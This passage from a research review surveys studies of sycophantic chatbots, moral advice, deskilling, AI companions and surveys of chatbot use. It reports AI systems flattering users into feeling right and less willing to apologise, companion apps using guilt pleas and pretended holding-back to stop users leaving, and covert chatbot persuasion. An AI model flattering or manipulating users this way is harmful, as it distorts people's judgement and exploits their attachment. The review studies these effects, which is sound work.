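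Cheng and colleagues replied in the same journal, in a piece also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. They agreed that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral. They got similar results when they used paid online workers as the baseline. They left open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less than strangers do.

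Meng's objection matters for the claim that chatbots flatter more than people do. If friends flatter just as much, someone who asks a chatbot instead of a friend may lose little, though anyone who wanted an impartial opinion still does not get one. The objection matters less for the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply and did not depend on how often people give either kind.

### What flattery did to people in a quarrel

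In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from Reddit in which the community had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that responded in one of these two ways. The flattering chatbot affirmed users about as often as leading commercial ones did. All 2,405 participants lived in the United States.

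Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

| Experiment | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone (804 people) | +2.07 points (62% higher) | −1.34 points (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to an AI or a person (801 people) | +1.55 points (43% higher) | −1.04 points (21% lower) |
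| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | +1.03 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

The effects were smallest when people discussed real conflicts of their own, where they had most at stake. People who remember a quarrel have more evidence to weigh against the chatbot's reply than people who have just read a paragraph about an imaginary one. The percentages imply that people who had talked to the flattering chatbot about a real conflict still rated their willingness to repair it at about 4.4, above the middle of the scale.

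The researchers also analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Writing a message is closer to conduct than giving a rating, though the researchers had not planned this analysis as a main test. Flattering replies also mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.

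Neither a cold, machine-like tone nor telling people that an AI had written the reply reduced the influence of flattery on either rating. Participants trusted the reply less and thought it was worse when they believed it came from an AI, but it changed their judgement about as much. The laptop experiments by Landes and colleagues had found the same gap between trust and influence. Flattery had more effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective, and many described the flattering chatbot as "fair" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own view.

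People also rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and in the live chats they were 13% more willing to return to the flattering chatbot with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues call this dependence, but wanting to return to an adviser is much milder than struggling to decide without one. None of the three experiments tested how people managed after losing access to the chatbot.

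A larger problem is that every participant got either approval or disapproval, so the experiments cannot show which one changed their minds. Suppose that, without advice, people would have rated themselves 5 out of 7 for being in the right. If flattery left them at 5 and disapproval lowered them to 4, the measured effect of flattery would be one point, even though flattery had changed nothing. The researchers considered a neutral reply, but found that people often took it as agreement.

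In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. A participant whose brother had treated her badly had an even chance of being assigned the chatbot that disapproved of her, and if it made her more willing to apologise, she may have been wrong to change her mind. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because a community of strangers had already judged who was at fault.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

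*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added the missing neutral condition and followed people for longer. The team, which included Cheng and Lee, ran five studies with 3,075 people. Its neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. GPT-4o tends to flatter by default, so the researchers had it reread its replies and remove any validating language.

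In one of three short initial studies, 228 people said they wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical information about equally from both. In another, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot. Those who used the flattering version reported getting more emotional support and recognition, but did not report getting more useful information.

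In the third trial, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally ask about their problem, then talked to a chatbot instead. After flattery, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand, and they felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. A woman who reads in a chatbot's reply that she was entitled to cancel dinner may therefore never ring the friend who would have told her to apologise.

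For the long trial, 1,364 American adults either talked to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot or had no assigned chatbot at all. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. The main results compare the flattering chatbot with the neutral one:

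| Outcome | Flattering compared with neutral | Size of the difference (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference | 0.08 |
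| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No detectable difference | 0.06 |

The last column divides the difference between the groups by the typical spread of people's scores. A value of 0.20 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the flattering group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Small shifts can still add up when hundreds of millions of people use a product, but they are little help in predicting what will happen to any one user.

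By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family. This is again a stated preference, and they were not spending less time with other people. The fall in social satisfaction also needs to be replicated, because the researchers preregistered it only as an exploratory measure. They think satisfaction fell because people compared others with the chatbot. People with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by others than by the chatbot, while the gap was only 0.13 points for those with the flattering one. That explanation fits the data, but the researchers controlled only which chatbot people used, not how well understood they felt, so something else may explain the link between feeling understood and social satisfaction.

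Several feared effects did not appear. People with the flattering chatbot were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one, and their well-being was no different. The effects were also no stronger among people with few social ties. The comparison with a neutral chatbot does not show whether using a chatbot for advice is better or worse than using none.

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each version without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. If they had chosen at random, about 33% would have done so. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their chosen version gave the most useful advice. If users could choose their chatbot's manner, many would probably choose a flattering one.

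### Did flattery make people blame others?

If a chatbot keeps telling people that they were right, they might come to think worse of the people they quarrel with, which could explain why they enjoyed other people's company less. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on another 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, those who used the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

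This is hard to reconcile with the finding that one flattering conversation made people surer they were right and less willing to apologise. The results may differ partly because the studies asked different questions. The woman who cancelled on her sister can decide she was entitled to rest without deciding her sister did anything wrong, and she may then see no need to apologise.

The choice of comparison probably matters more. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, whereas the blame study compared it with neutrality, which people tend to hear as mild agreement. If most people start out thinking they were right, flattery and neutrality would both leave that belief roughly unchanged, and only disapproval would weaken it. On this reading, a flattering adviser does much of its harm by failing to correct the user. That would still be a serious failing in an adviser people consult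 to check their own bias, but a neutral chatbot would have the same failing.

The two sets of results do not show whether this reading is correct or whether flattery actively distorts people's judgement. An experiment could test this by giving people with real conflicts flattering, neutral, disapproving or no advice, and asking them all how right they thought they were and how much they blamed the other person. The three-week trial had all four groups, but it mainly measured people's general attitudes rather than their judgement of a particular quarrel.

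### Does unaided moral judgement get worse?

If Vallor is right about moral deskilling, people who rely on an adviser will judge new cases less well on their own. This loss of skill is different from a changed verdict, and no published study appears to have tested for it by measuring people's unaided moral judgement after a period of AI use. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual work and narrative reviews.

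The closest evidence on moral judgement comes from *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of how long a chatbot's influence lasts. In it, 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgement and four with one that was not. The persuading chatbot made their ratings stricter or more lenient, as intended, and the ratings had moved further in that direction two weeks later. Ratings of the scenarios discussed with the other chatbot did not change. Participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them, and found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

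The sample is small, but the result counts against the suggestion by Landes and colleagues that the effects of AI moral advice fade quickly. It does not show a loss of moral skill, because someone who now judges a lie more harshly may be as good as before, or better, at noticing lies, weighing excuses and seeing the other side. Intellectual humility did not change over three weeks of flattery, which is mildly reassuring, but humility is only one part of good moral judgement.

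### Doctors who stopped getting help

Evidence about loss of skill in working adults comes mainly from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

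The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of those examined without it in the three months afterwards. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so another change at the clinics that winter could explain the decline.

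A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Three got worse and three got better. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but showed no clear gain or loss after it was removed.

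Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. People may look less carefully when they expect to have help again soon, and recover once they know they won't. If so, the Polish result shows a lapse in attention more than a loss of ability. The Norwegian study also did not count the smallest polyps, and the Polish study found no change in the number of advanced adenomas, so any loss may have been confined to small growths.

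The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed only a few colonoscopies in the last phase, and their growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) calls the evidence of lost skill a "signal", a label for findings that rest on a single study or a weak design.

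### Students who never did the practice

Evidence from education is stronger, but much of it concerns people who are still learning. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised marks on practice problems by 48%. When the students later sat an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had the tutor. *chat gpt as cognitive crutch* reports another randomised experiment, in which students who had studied with ChatGPT answered 57.5% of the questions correctly on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for those who had studied without it. These students had failed to learn something, which is closer to what Ess calls "no-skilling" than to losing a skill they already had.

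*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested adults on fractions, which most had presumably learned at school. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 11 problems, then lost it without warning. They got 71% of the last three problems right, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone throughout. The session took about 15 minutes. An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, but the way the researchers excluded weak participants may have inflated it.

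How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers later got 65% right, while those who had asked for hints got 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants had chosen how to use it. The few who ignored the AI got 89% right, well above the group that never had it, so the groups probably differed in ability or effort in ways that a short pretest had missed.

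Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, gave people practising fractions an assistant that offered guidance by default and a full answer only on request. Between problems, some participants also received feedback on how much help they had been requesting and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a full answer. On a later test without AI, it raised the odds of a correct answer by about half. Awarding points for using less help made no detectable difference.

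By analogy, a chatbot that gives a verdict should harm moral skill more than one that helps the user think. But the analogy is loose. Fractions and adenomas have right answers, so researchers could tell that performance fell. The doctors also did the same task many times a week, while someone may ask for moral advice once a month and still get far more practice by making dozens of small moral decisions every day without it.

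The colonoscopy software also gives a different kind of help from a chatbot. It marks a growth before the doctor has noticed anything, so it can replace the doctor's own noticing. A chatbot usually responds only when asked, so the woman still has to notice the problem herself. She might stop practising the next step, which is to imagine the afternoon from her sister's side and work out what she owes her. According to Stanford University, Cheng worries that users may get worse at a related skill, handling uncomfortable situations, because chatbots make it easy to avoid friction with other people.

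In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign people to spend several months either taking their personal conflicts to a chatbot or thinking them through without one, then give everyone new conflicts to judge alone. They could score how many relevant facts participants notice, whether participants can put the other person's case fairly, and whether they reach the same verdict when the roles are reversed. Researchers would need to repeat the test some weeks after the chatbot group had stopped using the chatbot, because the Polish and Norwegian results suggest that a drop in performance may disappear once people stop expecting help.

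## Trials and audits of AI companions

The woman who cancelled dinner could take her question to an AI companion she has talked to every evening for a year. Its reply might match a general chatbot's word for word, but it would seem to come from a friend. Companies design apps such as Replika and Character.ai for this kind of ongoing relationship. Several features make a product more of a companion, and each could give its moral verdicts more weight with users.

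| Feature | How it could add weight to a moral verdict |
|---|---|
| Persona: a lasting name, character and backstory | The verdict seems to come from someone whose judgement the user knows |
| Memory of earlier conversations | The companion can mention her last two quarrels with her sister, so its verdict looks better informed |
| Expressed affection | Ignoring the advice can feel like letting a friend down |
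| Messages the companion sends first | It can bring up her sister before she has asked for advice |
| Spoken voice | A warm or confident tone can suggest conviction, however weak the reasons are |
| Revenue tied to continued use | The company gains from verdicts that keep her in the app |

Some apps combine several of these. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review by relationship researchers, describes bots that seem to need the user to check on them every day, and apps that unlock new abilities for people who visit more often. Trials have tested voice, memory and expressed affection, but mostly for their effects on loneliness and attachment.

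### Text and voice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral professional voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned people to talk about anything they liked, answer a daily personal question, such as what they were most grateful for, or answer a daily impersonal question, such as one about history and technology.

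With time spent talking held constant, people in both voice groups ended the trial slightly less lonely than people who typed. They were also slightly less emotionally dependent, meaning they felt less need for the chatbot and less distress at being without it. The largest of these differences was in emotional dependence with the engaging voice, at 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The result for dependence runs against the common assumption that a humanlike voice draws people in.

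However, controlling for time spent may make the voice chatbots look better than they were. People typed for an average of 4.4 minutes a day, but talked to the neutral voice for 5.6 minutes and to the engaging voice for 6.2. Because the voices lengthened the conversations, controlling for time removes part of their effect. If longer conversations make people more dependent, the full effect of getting a voice chatbot was less favourable than the time-adjusted figures imply.

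It is not clear whether longer conversations make people more dependent, because participants chose how long to talk. Those who talked for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might have become lonelier and used ChatGPT more because of the breakup. The same doubt applies to the finding that the voices lost their advantage among the heaviest users. Even these users averaged no more than 28 minutes a day.

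The voices also changed what people talked about. People made more small talk with the engaging voice and asked the neutral voice for advice more often. People who typed revealed more about themselves than people who spoke. The trial did not measure whether anyone followed the advice, so it does not show whether spoken advice persuades people more than written advice.

### Varying how much affection a model shows

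Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the affection itself. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, that makes replies more relationship-seeking when added to the model's own numbers. Relationship-seeking replies contain more humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. The adjustment is simple:

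adjusted numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, is at its most affectionate at λ = 1, and is cold and formal at λ = −1. The researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B this way and randomly assigned one to each of 2,028 British adults, who talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations. The table compares people given relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with those given relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0).

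| Outcome, out of 100 | Difference |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Finding it engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (not detectable) |

Participants were randomly assigned to versions of the model, so these effects come from its behaviour and not from the kind of person who seeks out an affectionate chatbot. The outcome most relevant to moral advice is reliance, a combined score for acting on the AI's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. The model's affection raised reliance only slightly, and the combined score does not show whether people followed more advice. Discussing personal matters instead of policy raised reliance by 8.6 points,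 but people who had discussed government policy for a month had received little advice they could act on.

The affectionate versions became less appealing with use, going from 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session to only 4 points by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signals of dependency because they grew sadder about parting while liking the AI less. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if they also discuss personal matters. The estimates rest on one-sided statistical tests, which are easier to pass than the usual two-sided ones, and the pattern is much milder than being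 unable to cope without the AI.

Attachment peaked when the model's affection was set to about λ = 0.5, and people liked the most affectionate version less. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on the same scale, fairly close to that peak.

The model's memory hardly changed how attached people became, though they easily noticed when it remembered them. People also found the affectionate versions more personalised, even when those versions had no memory. *Tailored to you* found that closeness to an AI depended more on continued use than on personalisation. A companion that remembers the woman's earlier quarrels might still give more convincing advice about her sister, but neither study tested this.

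### Replies to a goodbye

At the end of the trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their AI. Users of commercial apps do this too. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot records. A farewell signals to the app that the user is about to leave, and most companion apps earn more from people who stay, through subscriptions, purchases or advertising.

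The researchers tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then send a standard farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers sorted them into six manipulative tactics or none. At least one tactic appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. None appeared in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

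The two coders agreed almost perfectly, which shows that they applied the categories consistently. Their agreement does not settle whether every category counts as manipulation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which a human friend might also do. Philosophers who require manipulation to be hidden would hesitate to call an open plea to stay manipulative. The audit also cannot show that anyone at the companies planned these replies.

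The researchers tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics from the audit. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
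| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints at one more thing to tell the user | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to hold the user back by the arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says that it exists only for the user and needs them | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

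Every tactic kept people longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. People stayed after the hint because they were curious. With the other tactics, people who wrote more tended to be angrier, and many used the extra messages to object. In a sample of conversations that continued, three quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, including one who told Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

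The hint worked without a bond between the person and the companion. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Neither conversation was long enough to show how someone would respond to a companion they had known for months.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 70 after the plea that the companion needed the user, and 74 after the imaginary grab. The hint averaged 43, which was not detectably different from the neutral reply, although people recognised it as more manipulative. The hint was also the tactic that kept people longest, so a company that watched only for complaints and cancellations would have little reason to remove it.

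Most of these replies have nothing to do with moral advice, but the plea does, because a companion that says it needs the user implies that leaving would wrong it. Guilt did not explain why people stayed with Jessie, but they had only just met her. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might find the plea harder to dismiss, and might give it some weight when deciding whether to spend an evening with a sister instead.

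### Whether attachment makes advice more persuasive

None of the 2026 experiments discussed here varied how attached people were to a chatbot and then measured whether its moral advice changed their minds, though several tested something close to this. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) describes an older month-long study by Bickmore and Picard, which showed that a program's efforts to build a relationship can affect how much people like and trust it. But the experiments on AI moral advice found that people who trust an adviser more may still not follow its advice more often.

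A friendly manner alone does not seem to make an AI more persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether an invented city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for flood risks. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. Its arguments were always the same, but some versions added praise and emojis, or explained the points in terms of the person's job or hobbies. The plain version was the most persuasive. Friendliness and tailoring each reduced the effect, and combining them did no better than the plain version. In every version, most people who had first approved the budget changed their decision. However, emojis from an unfamiliar assistant are very different from months of companionship, and the question was about public spending.

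In a longer experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 3,160 people first used a chatbot for four weeks, which gave them time to become familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, some of them unknowingly used a version that argued against their view on universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their views moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved people by 0.36, about ten times as much. Occasional covert arguments had little effect, even on people who had used the chatbot for weeks. But a moral adviser usually answers the question openly, so the larger figure may be the better guide to what a companion could do. The experiment did not test whether an unfamiliar chatbot would have persuaded people just as well.

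*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an assistant's earlier helpfulness made it more persuasive only when people had received feedback on its answers. Users seldom get clear feedback on moral advice, so a companion's influence may depend little on whether its past advice was good.

People may not need to like a chatbot for it to change their moral values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, participants liked the persuasive chatbot no more than the other one, though being liked more might have added to its effect.

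Attachment could also change where people go for advice. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. Feelings about one chatbot may also carry over to others. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports that people's feelings about their own companion strongly predicted how they saw a generic chatbot that the researchers gave them for a month. Some people may warm to any chatbot, though, which would produce the same pattern.

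### Evidence of benefit

AI companions can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites research in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also cites a six-week study in which college students with a wellness companion app improved in well-being compared with students without it.

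In another, less favourable study it describes, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly assigned person. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. But many lonely people have no such partner, and for them the comparison with YouTube may be more realistic.

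The longer trials found little lasting benefit. Average loneliness fell slightly in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, but they had no group without a chatbot and could not rule out other causes, such as holidays. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, affectionate versions improved people's mood more than cold ones immediately after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. The affectionate versions made no detectable difference to loneliness, anxiety, depression or general well-being. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy.

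Longer studies suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may increase each other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, and those who did so tended to become lonelier later. The researchers did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so something else may have caused both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

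A trial that took AI away from people gives firmer evidence of cause, though it studied ChatGPT users rather than users of AI companions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Those blocked for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect, and met more people in person. Some asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore cannot show how losing an AI companion would affect someone, and such a loss might make them lonelier.

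### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers disagree about what to call a strong bond with an AI companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that companions trigger the same responses as human attachment, in some ways more strongly, because they are always available and consistently affirming. A Harvard summary of the paper reports that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

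Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors were more sceptical. They reviewed 12 studies and concluded that these showed meaningful bonds but neither true attachment nor a distinct addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) explains that attachment in the psychological sense is more than enjoying someone's company. It has four parts: people want to stay close to the other, turn to them in distress, use them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffer when separated. Addiction requires not just frequent use but also signs such as losing control over the habit or continuing despite serious harm.

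This conclusion is only that the evidence is weak, so it does not rule out either condition. The review was not exhaustive, it covered work only up to 2025, and the records of its original search had not survived. Kirk and colleagues' trial would not meet the full definition of attachment either, because its measure of sadness at parting covers only one of the four parts.

Some researchers think addiction is a useful model. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, cite early clinical observations and propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares users' grief and anger after Replika removed erotic role-play to withdrawal. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes similar grief among users after an update changed their companions' personalities.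 Yet people also grieve for friends and pets without being addicted to them. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* therefore suggests looking for lasting trouble adapting to the loss, which a strong bond alone would not predict.

Neuroscience News reports on an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they were addicted to AI chatbots, or feared they might be. Some wrote of failed attempts to quit and of harm to their work or relationships. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the researchers partly blamed how companies design chatbots. The posts cannot show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose them for describing it. One of the three main patterns was an endless loop of questions and answers, so the problem need not involve affection.

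Existing questionnaires do not distinguish these patterns well. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found that only three of eight studies of emotional dependence on AI measured it as an emotional bond, while the other five used addiction frameworks. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* adds that some scales may confuse emotional dependence with dependence on a useful tool. On such a scale, a woman who misses her AI companion could score the same as one who feels nothing for it but cannot answer her sister's messages without consulting it.

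## What surveys and conversation records show

In a trial, researchers choose who talks to a chatbot and often what they talk about. Researchers have to survey users or study records of their conversations to learn how many people bring moral questions to a chatbot on their own initiative.

### Who reports asking for advice

Two national surveys give a rough idea of scale, although their figures are not specific to moral advice. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support, compared with about four in ten who used them to search for information. YouGov found that 13% of Americans, and 23% of those under 30, had confided in a chatbot about a problem or secret they had told nobody else, which means no friend could offer a second opinion on the chatbot's advice.

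Rainie and Husser (2026) asked more detailed questions in *The Rise of AI Companions*. In May 2026 they screened 4,031 American internet users and surveyed the 1,000 who used AI for emotional or social purposes, about 27% of the total after weighting. This group was broad, since 45% described AI as just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator.

| What Rainie and Husser asked about | Result among the 1,000 users |
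|---|---|
| Turning to AI for advice on "how to handle difficult situations with other people" | 53% agreed that they did, 32% disagreed |
| Ever having used AI to explore "family matters" | 31% |
| Ever having used AI to explore spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs | 26% |
| AI's help in making "personal decisions" | 59% found it very or moderately helpful |
| Whether AI "makes moral judgments about right and wrong" | 42% agreed, 28% disagreed |
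| Whether they would rather talk to AI or to friends and family | 11% chose AI, 59% friends and family, 27% valued both similarly |

If 53% of this group ask AI about difficult situations with other people, they make up about 14% of all the internet users screened. The true share is probably higher, because some of the people screened out may also have asked AI for such advice. Among those aged 18 to 44, 63% said they turned to AI for such advice, compared with 32% of those aged 45 and over. The figure was 61% for people with less active social lives and 47% for those with more active ones.

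The answers about moral judgement are harder to interpret. Someone who agrees that AI makes moral judgements may mean that it gives verdicts, that it has a moral sense, or just that it lectures. Among daily users, 58% agreed, compared with 18% of people who used AI a few times a year. Daily users may have seen more verdicts, or people who think AI makes moral judgements may use it more.

Zheng, Law and colleagues, in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, asked 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September, "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?" People answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). The researchers recruited both samples online and balanced them for sex, age, ethnicity and politics.

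The researchers predicted that religious people would ask chatbots for moral advice more often, although religious institutions have been wary of AI. The Vatican has warned against putting artefacts in God's place, and Catholic.com stripped an AI "priest" of its clerical title within two days of its launch, after a public backlash. As predicted, people in both samples who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from chatbots more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33). The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics. It is modest, since a correlation of 0.33 means that religious practice accounts for about 11% of the variation in how often people ask.

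Religious people seem to ask chatbots for moral advice more often mainly because they seek moral advice more often in general. They also turned more often to 13 other sources, none of them AI or explicitly religious, and this accounted for most of the link between religiosity and asking chatbots. Seeing chatbots as trusted authorities on morality accounted for a smaller part. Once the researchers had controlled for these two factors, general respect for authority and a tendency to see chatbots as humanlike explained nothing more. Frequent chatbot use looks less worrying when people also ask other sources, because they can compare the answers. Religious people were not turning to chatbots for lack of anyone else to ask, since the link was stronger among people who said they had good access to other sources.

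People completed these questionnaires in one sitting, so the results cannot show what causes what. They also reported prayer, advice from other sources and advice from AI on the same seven-point scale. People who tend to pick high numbers would have seemed both more devout and keener on advice, which could explain some of the correlation.

The results of all such surveys probably depend heavily on wording. The woman who asked a chatbot whether she was wrong to cancel dinner with her sister might say she never seeks moral advice from AI, because she thinks of the dinner as a family matter. She would probably say yes if asked whether she consults AI about difficult situations with other people, but so would someone who only wanted tips on getting a noisy neighbour to turn the music down.

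### How researchers graded 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by studying what people typed in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. They wanted to know how often a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that did not fit their values. They graded each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe.

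| Kind of distortion | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality: false beliefs about the facts | Claude backs a questionable belief or gives biased information | Claude confirms a delusion or makes information up |
| Value judgement: verdicts that do not reflect the user's own values | The user regularly asks Claude for verdicts, such as whether they are a good person | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude, for example by trusting no other ethical guidance |
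| Action: conduct that does not fit the user's values | The user regularly leaves some significant decisions or actions to Claude | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, in several areas of life |

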